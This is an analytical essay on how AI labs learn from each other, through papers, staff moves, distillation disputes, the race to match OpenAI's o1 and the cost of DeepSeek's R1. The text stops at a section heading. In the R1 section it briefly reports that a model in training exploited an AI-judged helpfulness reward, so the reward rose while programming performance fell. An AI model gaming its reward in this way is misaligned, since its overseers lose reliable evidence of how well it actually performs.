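Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but increased their risk of a setback. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and when their opponent had just chosen it. The researchers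 looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. The participants were individuals playing a short game, with no board, regulator or public to answer to, so the result is only weak evidence of how labs behave when they fall behind, though it is a reason to study such labs more closely.

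## How knowledge passes from one lab to another

A lab that makes a discovery keeps its advantage only until rivals learn enough to match it. They may learn just that something works, or they may be able to download the finished model. The more they learn, the less research they have to repeat.

The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew how a new product or process worked within about a year. AI labs have some channels that those companies lacked. For example, a lab can use the outputs of a rival's model to help train its own.

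### Papers and open weights

A paper can pass on anything from a general direction to a full recipe. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its network design and the mixture of training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out all three, citing competition and safety. Google DeepMind has also become more cautious about publishing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

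The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Companies were especially secretive about training data and compute. The researchers changed their questions between the two editions, so a stricter test may explain part of the fall.

Some labs still give away their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A rival can run such a model the same day, adapt it and study its design. This saves the rival from building the model, but the rival learns less about how to build the next one because the weights do not reveal the training data or the experiments that failed.

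DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and detailed technical reports. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that anyone can now build a model as good as DeepSeek's V3 for about $5 million, because DeepSeek has already done the research. That figure covers only training, not the cost of adapting the methods to another lab's systems. Large American labs also read these reports, as Epoch AI points out, so a small lab that publishes its methods helps its richest competitors too.

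### Researchers who change employer

Researchers who move to another lab bring a lot of knowledge that papers leave out, such as which settings matter and which promising ideas failed. A single recruit could therefore save a lab from repeating several of its rival's experiments.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, counted staff moves between AI labs in its *State of Talent Report* (2025). Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures predate Meta's large hiring campaign in the summer of 2025, and they don't measure what the people who moved knew.

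Money probably draws more researchers towards the labs with the most compute than away from them. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while those at DeepSeek earn between $100,000 and $200,000. Pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

California law makes these moves easy. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher in San Francisco can resign from one lab and start at another within days. Britain allows such agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff away from competitors for up to a year, on full pay. Much of what those staff know could be out of date by the time they can join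 a competitor, given that the top model on Epoch AI's index has recently kept its place for a median of seven weeks.

Employees in California still may not take trade secrets with them when they leave. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain xAI's secrets, which OpenAI denied. A federal judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centres while he was working with Chinese companies.

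All three cases involve copied files, which leave a trail, but companies can hardly trace what a researcher remembers. American trade-secret law can also protect knowledge of what doesn't work, though a former employer would struggle to prove that a rival had skipped an experiment because of that knowledge.

### Informal talk and shared suppliers

Researchers at different labs also meet at conferences and parties, and many of them used to be colleagues. Epoch AI mentions gossip as one way discoveries spread, but nobody seems to have measured how much AI labs learn from each other this way. In *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987), Eric von Hippel found that engineers at competing American steel mills routinely helped each other with technical problems. He argued that trading know-how makes sense when it gives neither company a decisive advantage. If AI researchers behave similarly, talk would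 spread many small improvements but few of the discoveries labs most want to protect.

Suppliers can spread knowledge between labs without anyone disclosing confidential information. Every lab that buys a new Nvidia chip also gets software that speeds up common kinds of training. Other companies sell expert-written examples and practice tasks. Goldstein and Salib consider such tasks central to current progress because models increasingly learn by attempting problems in simulated environments. If a supplier sells similar tasks to several labs, each lab doesn't have to design its own, but their models may become more alike.

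A supplier also learns what each customer is trying to improve. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a large provider of training data, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI cut back their work with it. They evidently saw a rival's stake in their supplier as a risk, though this does not show that Scale AI had leaked anything. Confidentiality agreements are supposed to prevent such leaks, but outsiders rarely find out whether they do.

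### News of a success and the product itself

Knowing that something works can change a lab's plans. Suppose a lab gives a new method a 20% chance of success. Testing it would cost $50 million and success would be worth $150 million, so the attempt is worth only $30 million on average and the lab doesn't try. Then a rival announces a model that clearly uses the method, but explains nothing about it. If the lab now puts its own chances at 80%, the attempt is worth $120 million on average, which is more than the test would cost.

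AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-documented example. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came close to reproducing it within seven months. On a standard set of proteins, the team's RoseTTAFold was 80.3% accurate, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and it used roughly half the compute. The team came from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had worked on protein structure for more than two decades. A less experienced group would probably have learned much less from the same outline. Other AI companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first.

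Once a product is on sale, rivals can measure its strengths within days and guess at its design. Epoch AI, for instance, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they could have several times fewer parameters than the models they imitate. Such testing shows rivals what to aim for but reveals little about how the lab trained the product, particularly if the lab hides the model's intermediate reasoning.

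### Training on another model's answers

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible next word. In current disputes, it usually means training on the larger model's written answers. These answers contain worked examples of the larger model's skills, but not its weights or the method used to train it.

Training examples taken from a rival's model have become more valuable as labs have changed how they train. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from those that succeed. A rival that trains on the finished model's answers benefits from this search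 without paying for most of it.

DeepSeek tested how much distillation from its reasoning model, R1, can achieve by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI lists the results on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students; MATH, a broader set of competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
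|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about nine-tenths of R1's score on each test, with far fewer parameters than R1's 671 billion, of which R1 uses 37 billion for each word. The smallest student did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would earn. DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without R1's examples, and it reached only 47% on AIME, so copying a stronger model worked better than trial and error for a model of that size.

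These results may exaggerate what a rival could do. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning for every example, while American labs usually hide their models' reasoning. The three tests also cover only a few of the skills that customers want. Epoch AI estimates that the student models reached their GPQA scores with several times less initial training compute than ordinary models would need, and their MATH scores with at least hundreds of times less. A gap this large suggests that neither test is a good measure of the general saving in compute.

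### The accusations against Chinese labs

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) gives the most detailed public figures on distillation between rivals. The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

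| Lab | Exchanges | Main skills | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, using tools and computers | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using tools | 130 billion |

DeepSeek trained the student models it distilled from R1 on about 4 billion tokens. MiniMax would have had more than 30 times as much, enough to make a real difference to a model. The amount attributed to DeepSeek is small, and according to Anthropic, some of it came from having Claude grade answers, which would let DeepSeek use Claude's judgement in its own reinforcement learning. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

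Outsiders cannot check these figures, because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and has long supported restricting chip exports to China. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how many a lab used in training or how much its models improved. For *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, Liu (2026) asked all three companies for comment and printed no reply. The article also describes an OpenAI memo to Congress accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American research.

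The dispute grew during the year. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba (Osmonbekov, 2026). In September, three American security agencies claimed that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024 and that distillation was the core of their strategy (Caixin Global, 2026). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a large scale (Ruberry, 2026).

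Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to establish what one lab gained from another. In July, a White House adviser accused the company of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to build its Kimi K3 model. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That is a good argument against Fable 5 being the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot may still have used older models.

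In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers to Claude, mostly to Opus models, and believed that Moonshot then trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had already said that claims of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

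Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for an article that appeared in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In one 2024 project, a university team used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. The documents show that the practice is common, but most of the projects they describe are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic alleges.

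Similar wording is weaker evidence of distillation. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, which could result from deliberate distillation or from training on web pages containing chatbot answers. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases that suggests DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but is unsure how much weight to give either claim.

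### Whether copying can close a tenfold compute gap

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs so far behind could make up the difference by using their compute more efficiently. It considered original research, reproducing rivals' methods, and distillation. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer labs more, because doubling every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

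Epoch AI expected original research to favour richer labs, if anyone, since they can run more experiments. It thought reproduction would help both sides, and that distillation might let poorer labs match most frontier abilities with several times less compute. It concluded that copying narrows a tenfold gap but probably doesn't close it.

The claim about reproduction is plausible, but the argument for it is incomplete. Knowledge flows in both directions, but not necessarily in equal amounts. If the leader knows ten useful methods and the follower knows five of those and one of its own, the follower could learn five methods and the leader only one. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because many Chinese labs publish their methods and the leading American labs mostly do not.

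Epoch AI also cites research in which a 10% rise in other companies' spending on similar technology increased a company's market value by 2% to 3%. If the same relation held for much larger increases, a tenfold rise in that spending would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2, far less than ten. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the two quantities aren't directly comparable, and a company's market value may be a poor measure of how good its models are.

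The paper also argues that even if a follower understood a new method immediately, it might need three months for a training run, during which the leader would continue to improve. This argument is strongest for methods that require training a model from scratch. A lab can add examples distilled from a rival's newest answers near the end of training, so it may be able to use them sooner.

The estimate for distillation matters most and has the weakest support. One of Epoch AI's examples is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its method, so its contribution was at most sixfold. In another example, people preferred GPT-5's answers to those of its smaller version only 56% of the time, though the smaller model did noticeably worse on some tests. These examples compare training data and model size, which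 don't convert directly into compute.

By a rough calculation, a several-fold gain could save a trailing lab several months. Suppose a leading lab's compute quadruples each year, as OpenAI's recently did, and algorithmic efficiency triples, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute would be about 11 months behind. If distillation made its compute three times as effective, it would be just under six months behind.

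This is close to an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times. Researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones, and Khan thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, because every input is rough. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data.

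Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic says new defences have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it doubts the effect will last. If OpenAI and Google also cut off most distillation and the Chinese labs don't fall further behind over the following year, distillation was probably less important than its critics claim. An early hint comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not distil rivals' models and acknowledged that it was falling behind as a result.

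Distillation affects how fast followers move far more than how fast the frontier advances. Zhang objected that it helps a lab catch up but makes it hard to overtake the leader. Staff moves, published methods and news of success may therefore matter more to how much work the leading labs duplicate, although distillation has left the most public evidence.

### Why followers still need their own research

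In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the concept of the same name, a company's ability to recognise, understand and apply useful outside knowledge. They argued that companies acquire this ability largely through their own research. A lab that had never trained a large model could read a rival's full recipe and still not know why its own training run kept failing.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiment compute than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still need to do research despite copying. Some of those experiments may also be needed to adapt what a lab has copied, as the idea of absorptive capacity suggests. A lab also can't acquire every skill through distillation. Lambert argues that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires the lab to do its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

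Sharing results saves less than the full cost of the research behind them. If a discovery cost one lab $600 million and another needs $50 million of experiments to use it, the second lab saves $550 million. A lab that cut its own research to almost nothing might have to spend much more to use the next discovery.

### Savings for followers and rewards for the leader

Suppose a discovery costs a lab $600 million and earns it an extra $100 million for each month that rivals lack it. If rivals need nine months to catch up, the lab earns $900 million and makes a profit of $300 million. If they need only four, it loses $200 million and would have been better off waiting for someone else to go first.

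Quick copying saves the industry a lot of money once the discovery exists. Five labs that each made it separately would spend $600 million each, or $3 billion in total. If one lab makes it and four copy it for $50 million each, they spend $800 million. But if every lab expects to be copied within four months, none has a financial reason to start, because in this example a lab's lead must last six months for it to break even on going first.

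Goldstein and Salib argue that followers can offer models nearly as good as the best ones about six months later and at much lower cost, which keeps prices down and makes a lasting monopoly unlikely. They also argue that some market power can be essential for innovation, since companies need to expect a reward.

Anthropic's response to distillation gives some idea of what copying costs a leading lab. Its new defences might cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue. The company says its concern is national security, so not all of that sum reflects commercial harm, but a company preparing to sell shares would be unlikely to give up that much over a minor problem.

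So far, copying has not stopped the leading labs from increasing their research budgets very quickly. They can earn a lot even from a short lead, and many customers want the best model available. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, a lab also has to keep doing research if it wants to learn from its rivals. The incentive to invest could weaken if copying became much faster or if customers became content with six-month-old models.

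The channels differ most in how much detail they carry and in how well anyone has measured them.

| Channel | What passes | Delay | Main obstacle | Evidence in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | A direction or a full recipe | None once published; labs may wait months to publish | Secrecy | Good |
| Open weights | A finished model | None once released | The owner's choice to keep weights private | Good |
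| Staff moves | Recipes, judgement, knowledge of failures | Days in California, up to a year in Britain | Trade-secret law, non-compete agreements | Counts of moves, but not of what people knew |
| Informal talk | Hints and small improvements | Unknown | Confidentiality | Anecdotes |
| Shared suppliers | Tools, data, practice tasks | None once delivered | Contracts | Few documented cases |
| News of a success | Proof that something works | Months to reproduce the result | Lack of detail | A few good cases |
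| Study of a product | Abilities, speed, clues to size | Days | Hidden reasoning | Limited |
| Distillation | Skills contained in answers | A day to start collecting, longer to train | Restricted access, hidden reasoning | Strong for small models, disputed for rivals near the frontier |

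## How fast rivals match a new result: the case of reasoning models

Reasoning models offer the best-documented timeline of AI labs matching a rival's discovery. OpenAI announced the first one in September 2024, and within six months at least six other companies had their own. One of them, DeepSeek, published its method in detail, so outsiders can see how it built its model and part of what it spent.

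Labs train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass tests. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problems. It learns to work through longer solutions, check its steps and start again when an approach fails.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company's announcement, reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, compared with 9% for GPT-4o. o1-preview, the version customers could use, solved 45%.

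OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and that scores rose steadily as the model trained more and spent longer reasoning. It published a few examples of that reasoning but did not describe the learning algorithm, the training problems or the amount of compute. Customers saw only a summary of the model's reasoning, and the company listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the rest. Rivals therefore knew that the approach worked and would probably improve with scale, but they had no detailed method to copy.

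| Announced | Model | Company | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 130 |
| 19 February 2025 | Grok 3 mini | xAI | 160 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 |

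R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, slightly more than the 79.2% solved by the version of o1 dated 17 December. R1 therefore matched o1 on this test about four months after OpenAI first announced o1, and about one month after the version it equalled. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger model, a month before R1 came out.

The American companies' next models were OpenAI's o3-mini (released on 31 January), Grok 3 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They scored within one point of each other on Epoch AI's capability index, and each score had an uncertainty range about nine points wide.

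### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made R1-Zero. The team started with V3-Base, a model it had already trained on ordinary text, and applied reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions. During training, the model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

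The learning algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), generates 16 answers to each question and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Aᵢ, the answer's advantage, determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a starting model that can already solve some of the problems.

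PPO, the older standard algorithm, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward from an unfinished answer. GRPO doesn't use this second model, which saves memory and computation. When the team compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer computing resources and less tuning.

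R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempted answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero was a poor product, however. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it was weak at general tasks such as writing. To make R1, the team went through four further stages:

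1. They trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, many of them adapted from R1-Zero's own.
2. They ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. They used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on both.
4. They ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

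Another AI model set the rewards for helpfulness, and a model in training can learn to exploit that model's judgement. In one test, Guo and colleagues saw these rewards rise while performance on programming problems fell, so they used them only in the last 400 training steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey of these methods, explains that preference rewards became practical only after the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning reliable.

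The additional stages did little for R1's mathematics and science. The AIME score rose by two points from R1-Zero to R1, and the score on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, fell from 75.8% to 71.5%. The stages helped much more with programming, where the score on one test, LiveCodeBench, rose from 50.0% to 65.9%, and with general requests, where the score on one test rose from 53.6 to 92.3. Nearly all of R1's ability in mathematics came from the first and simplest procedure, which must have made it easier for other labs to follow.

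### What the training cost

A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025 and put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000. This covers 147,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000, R1 for $82,000 and the preparation of training examples for $10,000.

These figures leave out the cost of V3-Base, the trial runs on a smaller model and the researchers' pay. Goldstein and Salib estimate that training a model like V3 costs about $5 million, 17 times as much as the reasoning training. A lab might pay the $294,000 for the last step if it already had the base model and knew what to do.

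Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, including its base model, V3, and gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. The difference is mainly between the two base models. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little, while V3 accounts for 3.3 × 10²⁴ of R1's total, according to Epoch AI's data. The estimates therefore don't show that matching o1 cost a tenth as much as discovering how to build it. A fair comparison would require knowing what OpenAI spent on the experiments that led to o1, including the failed ones, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

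The training was also fast, taking less than 12 days in all. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and about 80 hours on R1. A lab with a finished base model can therefore train it to reason within weeks, so most of the time a rival takes to catch up is probably spent finding out what works.

### Duplicated work, checks and new knowledge

The followers duplicated some work. OpenAI already knew that reinforcement learning on checkable problems could produce strong reasoning, and six other companies then paid to establish this for their own models. Six training runs at R1's price would cost less than $2 million, which is trivial for this industry. The experiments behind those runs probably cost much more, but the labs have published too little about them for anyone to calculate the total.

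The early repeats were also useful checks. DeepSeek obtained o1-like results with a different base model, which made it less likely that OpenAI's success depended on something specific to its own systems. By the sixth company, another success added almost no further evidence for that conclusion. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek also opened its models to outside scientists for the review in *Nature*, which is rare for an AI company. In the same article, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said this lets others verify and improve the algorithms.

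DeepSeek's clearest contribution to public knowledge was to show, with R1-Zero, that a model could learn to reason at this level without human-written solutions. Guo and colleagues also reported that they avoided AI-judged rewards for reasoning problems because they expected the model to exploit them at large scale. They found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language slightly lowered its programming scores, and that putting worked examples in a prompt made R1's answers worse. Each of these findings could save another lab from running an experiment.

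OpenAI may already have known everything DeepSeek found in developing R1. If it did, DeepSeek's experiments were duplicated work by the strict definition, even though every other lab learned from them. Because OpenAI, the leading lab, kept its work secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of R1 was new to the industry. Its low cost is most likely to have been new, since OpenAI had less need to economise.

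Each company also gained some narrower knowledge by fitting the method to its own base model, data and chips.

### Whether the followers copied

DeepSeek probably combined its own research with what it learned from o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, it had already published GRPO, the reinforcement learning method it later used to train R1, in a paper on training models to do mathematics. OpenAI's announcement then gave it a strong reason to try the method on a much larger scale.

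DeepSeek is less likely to have built R1 mainly by training on o1's answers. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from customers, and the text used to train V3-Base ended in July 2024, before o1-preview was public. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. That is the company's own account, and OpenAI has accused the company of distillation.

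Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3-Base may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. This could matter because GRPO can only strengthen what the starting model sometimes gets right. It is unclear how much those pages contributed.

Anthropic may have moved even faster. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that the company rebuilt the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If this is true, either Anthropic already had most of the pieces or the method was simple enough to rebuild from a hint. Its first public reasoning model came out more than five months after o1-preview, so release dates can greatly overstate how long a rival needed to match a result.

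If the followers worked independently and would have kept to the same schedule without o1, the public would have waited 69 more days for its first reasoning model of this kind, and about four months for one as good as o1 in mathematics. In that case, the industry paid for the same discovery several times and got it a few months sooner, though the duplicate work also meant that the discovery didn't depend on OpenAI succeeding.

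If o1 prompted the other labs to start, their models would have arrived later without it. For example, if DeepSeek would otherwise have begun its large-scale training nine months later, R1 would have appeared 13 months after o1-preview instead of four. If o1 did have this effect, the later models cost the industry little, but every lab depended on OpenAI to go first. The release dates don't show whether it did. That would require knowing what each lab had planned before 12 September 2024.

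R1 probably made much less difference to the frontier. Google already had a reasoning model, and OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic released theirs within five weeks of R1, too soon for DeepSeek's paper to have been the main cause. R1 mattered more to companies and universities that depend on published methods and free models. Without R1, even they might not have waited long for a published method, because Moonshot released a technical report on Kimi k1.5 the same week.

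### The rebuilding of AlphaFold 2

The academic team that nearly matched AlphaFold 2 within seven months offers a cleaner test of what followers can do with only an outline of a method, because DeepMind had not yet released the system and the team could not train on its outputs. According to Epoch AI, the team knew that AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's structure in one continuous process from the sequences of related proteins, that it used attention, the main mechanism in transformers, and that one component handled rotations in space consistently. They did not know the detailed design, how DeepMind had measured errors during training, or its other training methods.

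The team trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, so most of the seven months presumably went into design and experiments. The system still fell about ten points short in accuracy, which suggests the missing details mattered. The labs that followed o1 came closer in less time, at least in mathematics, but they had larger budgets and a product they could study.

DeepMind published its full method on 15 July 2021, the same day that the RoseTTAFold paper appeared, so having a second system saved the field little time. If DeepMind had kept its method secret, RoseTTAFold would have been far more valuable, because other researchers could have used a nearly equal system without waiting for DeepMind. The value of repeating a result can therefore depend on whether the leading lab later publishes its method.

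### How far open models are behind now

The most regular measurements of followers compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones.

| Ability | Measured by | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| Cyber capability | AISI | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capability | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
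| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

For the general figure, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. By this generous standard, the average lag was four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher. An earlier edition, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months by the generous standard.

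The trend is less clear in cyber capability, such as skill at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of the gap between open and frontier models in 2026. The lag had fallen from between six and ten months to between four and seven, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI later estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index, but the two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again.

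In a separate study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Lyptus also found that the length of the cyber tasks the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could.

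These figures only approximate the lag between a follower and a leader. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba releases many open models but keeps its best ones closed. A company can therefore be closer to the frontier than its open models are. The closed labs also hold back some of their strongest models, which makes the measured gap too small.

### Why a short lag does not prove cheap copying

A follower may have started long before the leader announced anything. Suppose two labs each spend a year and $600 million on the same discovery without learning from each other, and one starts four months after the other. It also finishes four months later. A third lab might wait for the announcement and then copy the result in four months for $50 million. Outsiders would see the same four-month lag for both followers.

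The leader's announcement is also a poor starting point for measuring the lag. OpenAI had presumably finished most of its work on o1 before September 2024. If it had a working version three months earlier, DeepSeek was seven months behind when it released R1, rather than four. Followers can also delay their releases, and the two delays may not be equal.

A lab can match a rival on a benchmark without matching its general ability. Guo and colleagues found that R1 did as well as o1 in mathematics but worse on some other tests. They took o1's scores from official reports.

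| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider, editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA, recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers should help most in mathematics. Recalling obscure facts depends much more on the base model, and R1 was 17 points behind on that. Measuring the lag on AIME alone would have missed this gap.

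Test questions can also end up in the training data. DeepSeek removed about six million texts from its mathematical data because they overlapped with test material, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not catch reworded questions. Epoch AI reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because developers of open models work harder to raise scores on public tests. If so, the four-month figure for general capability is probably too low.

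## What one pooled project would gain and lose

By the estimates for December 2025, the five labs together had about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the time OpenAI would need to reach the combined total is

ln(3.5) / ln(4) = 0.90 years

or about 11 months. A merger would give one project that much compute at once. The gain would come only once, because the project's compute would then grow no faster than the labs' combined total would have grown anyway. The calculation also ignores differences between chips and the distances between data centres, and it compares amounts of compute, which may not translate directly into progress.

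Pooling would save more time if compute grew more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which cannot continue indefinitely. If a lab's compute tripled each year, as the world's stock of AI compute roughly did in 2025, the same merger would equal 14 months of growth. If it doubled each year, the merger would equal 22 months.

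The extra compute would speed up discovery by a similar amount only if compute is what limits research, the merged project uses its chips as well as the separate labs did, and its managers run it as well as the best lab was run.

### Whether large experiments are the bottleneck

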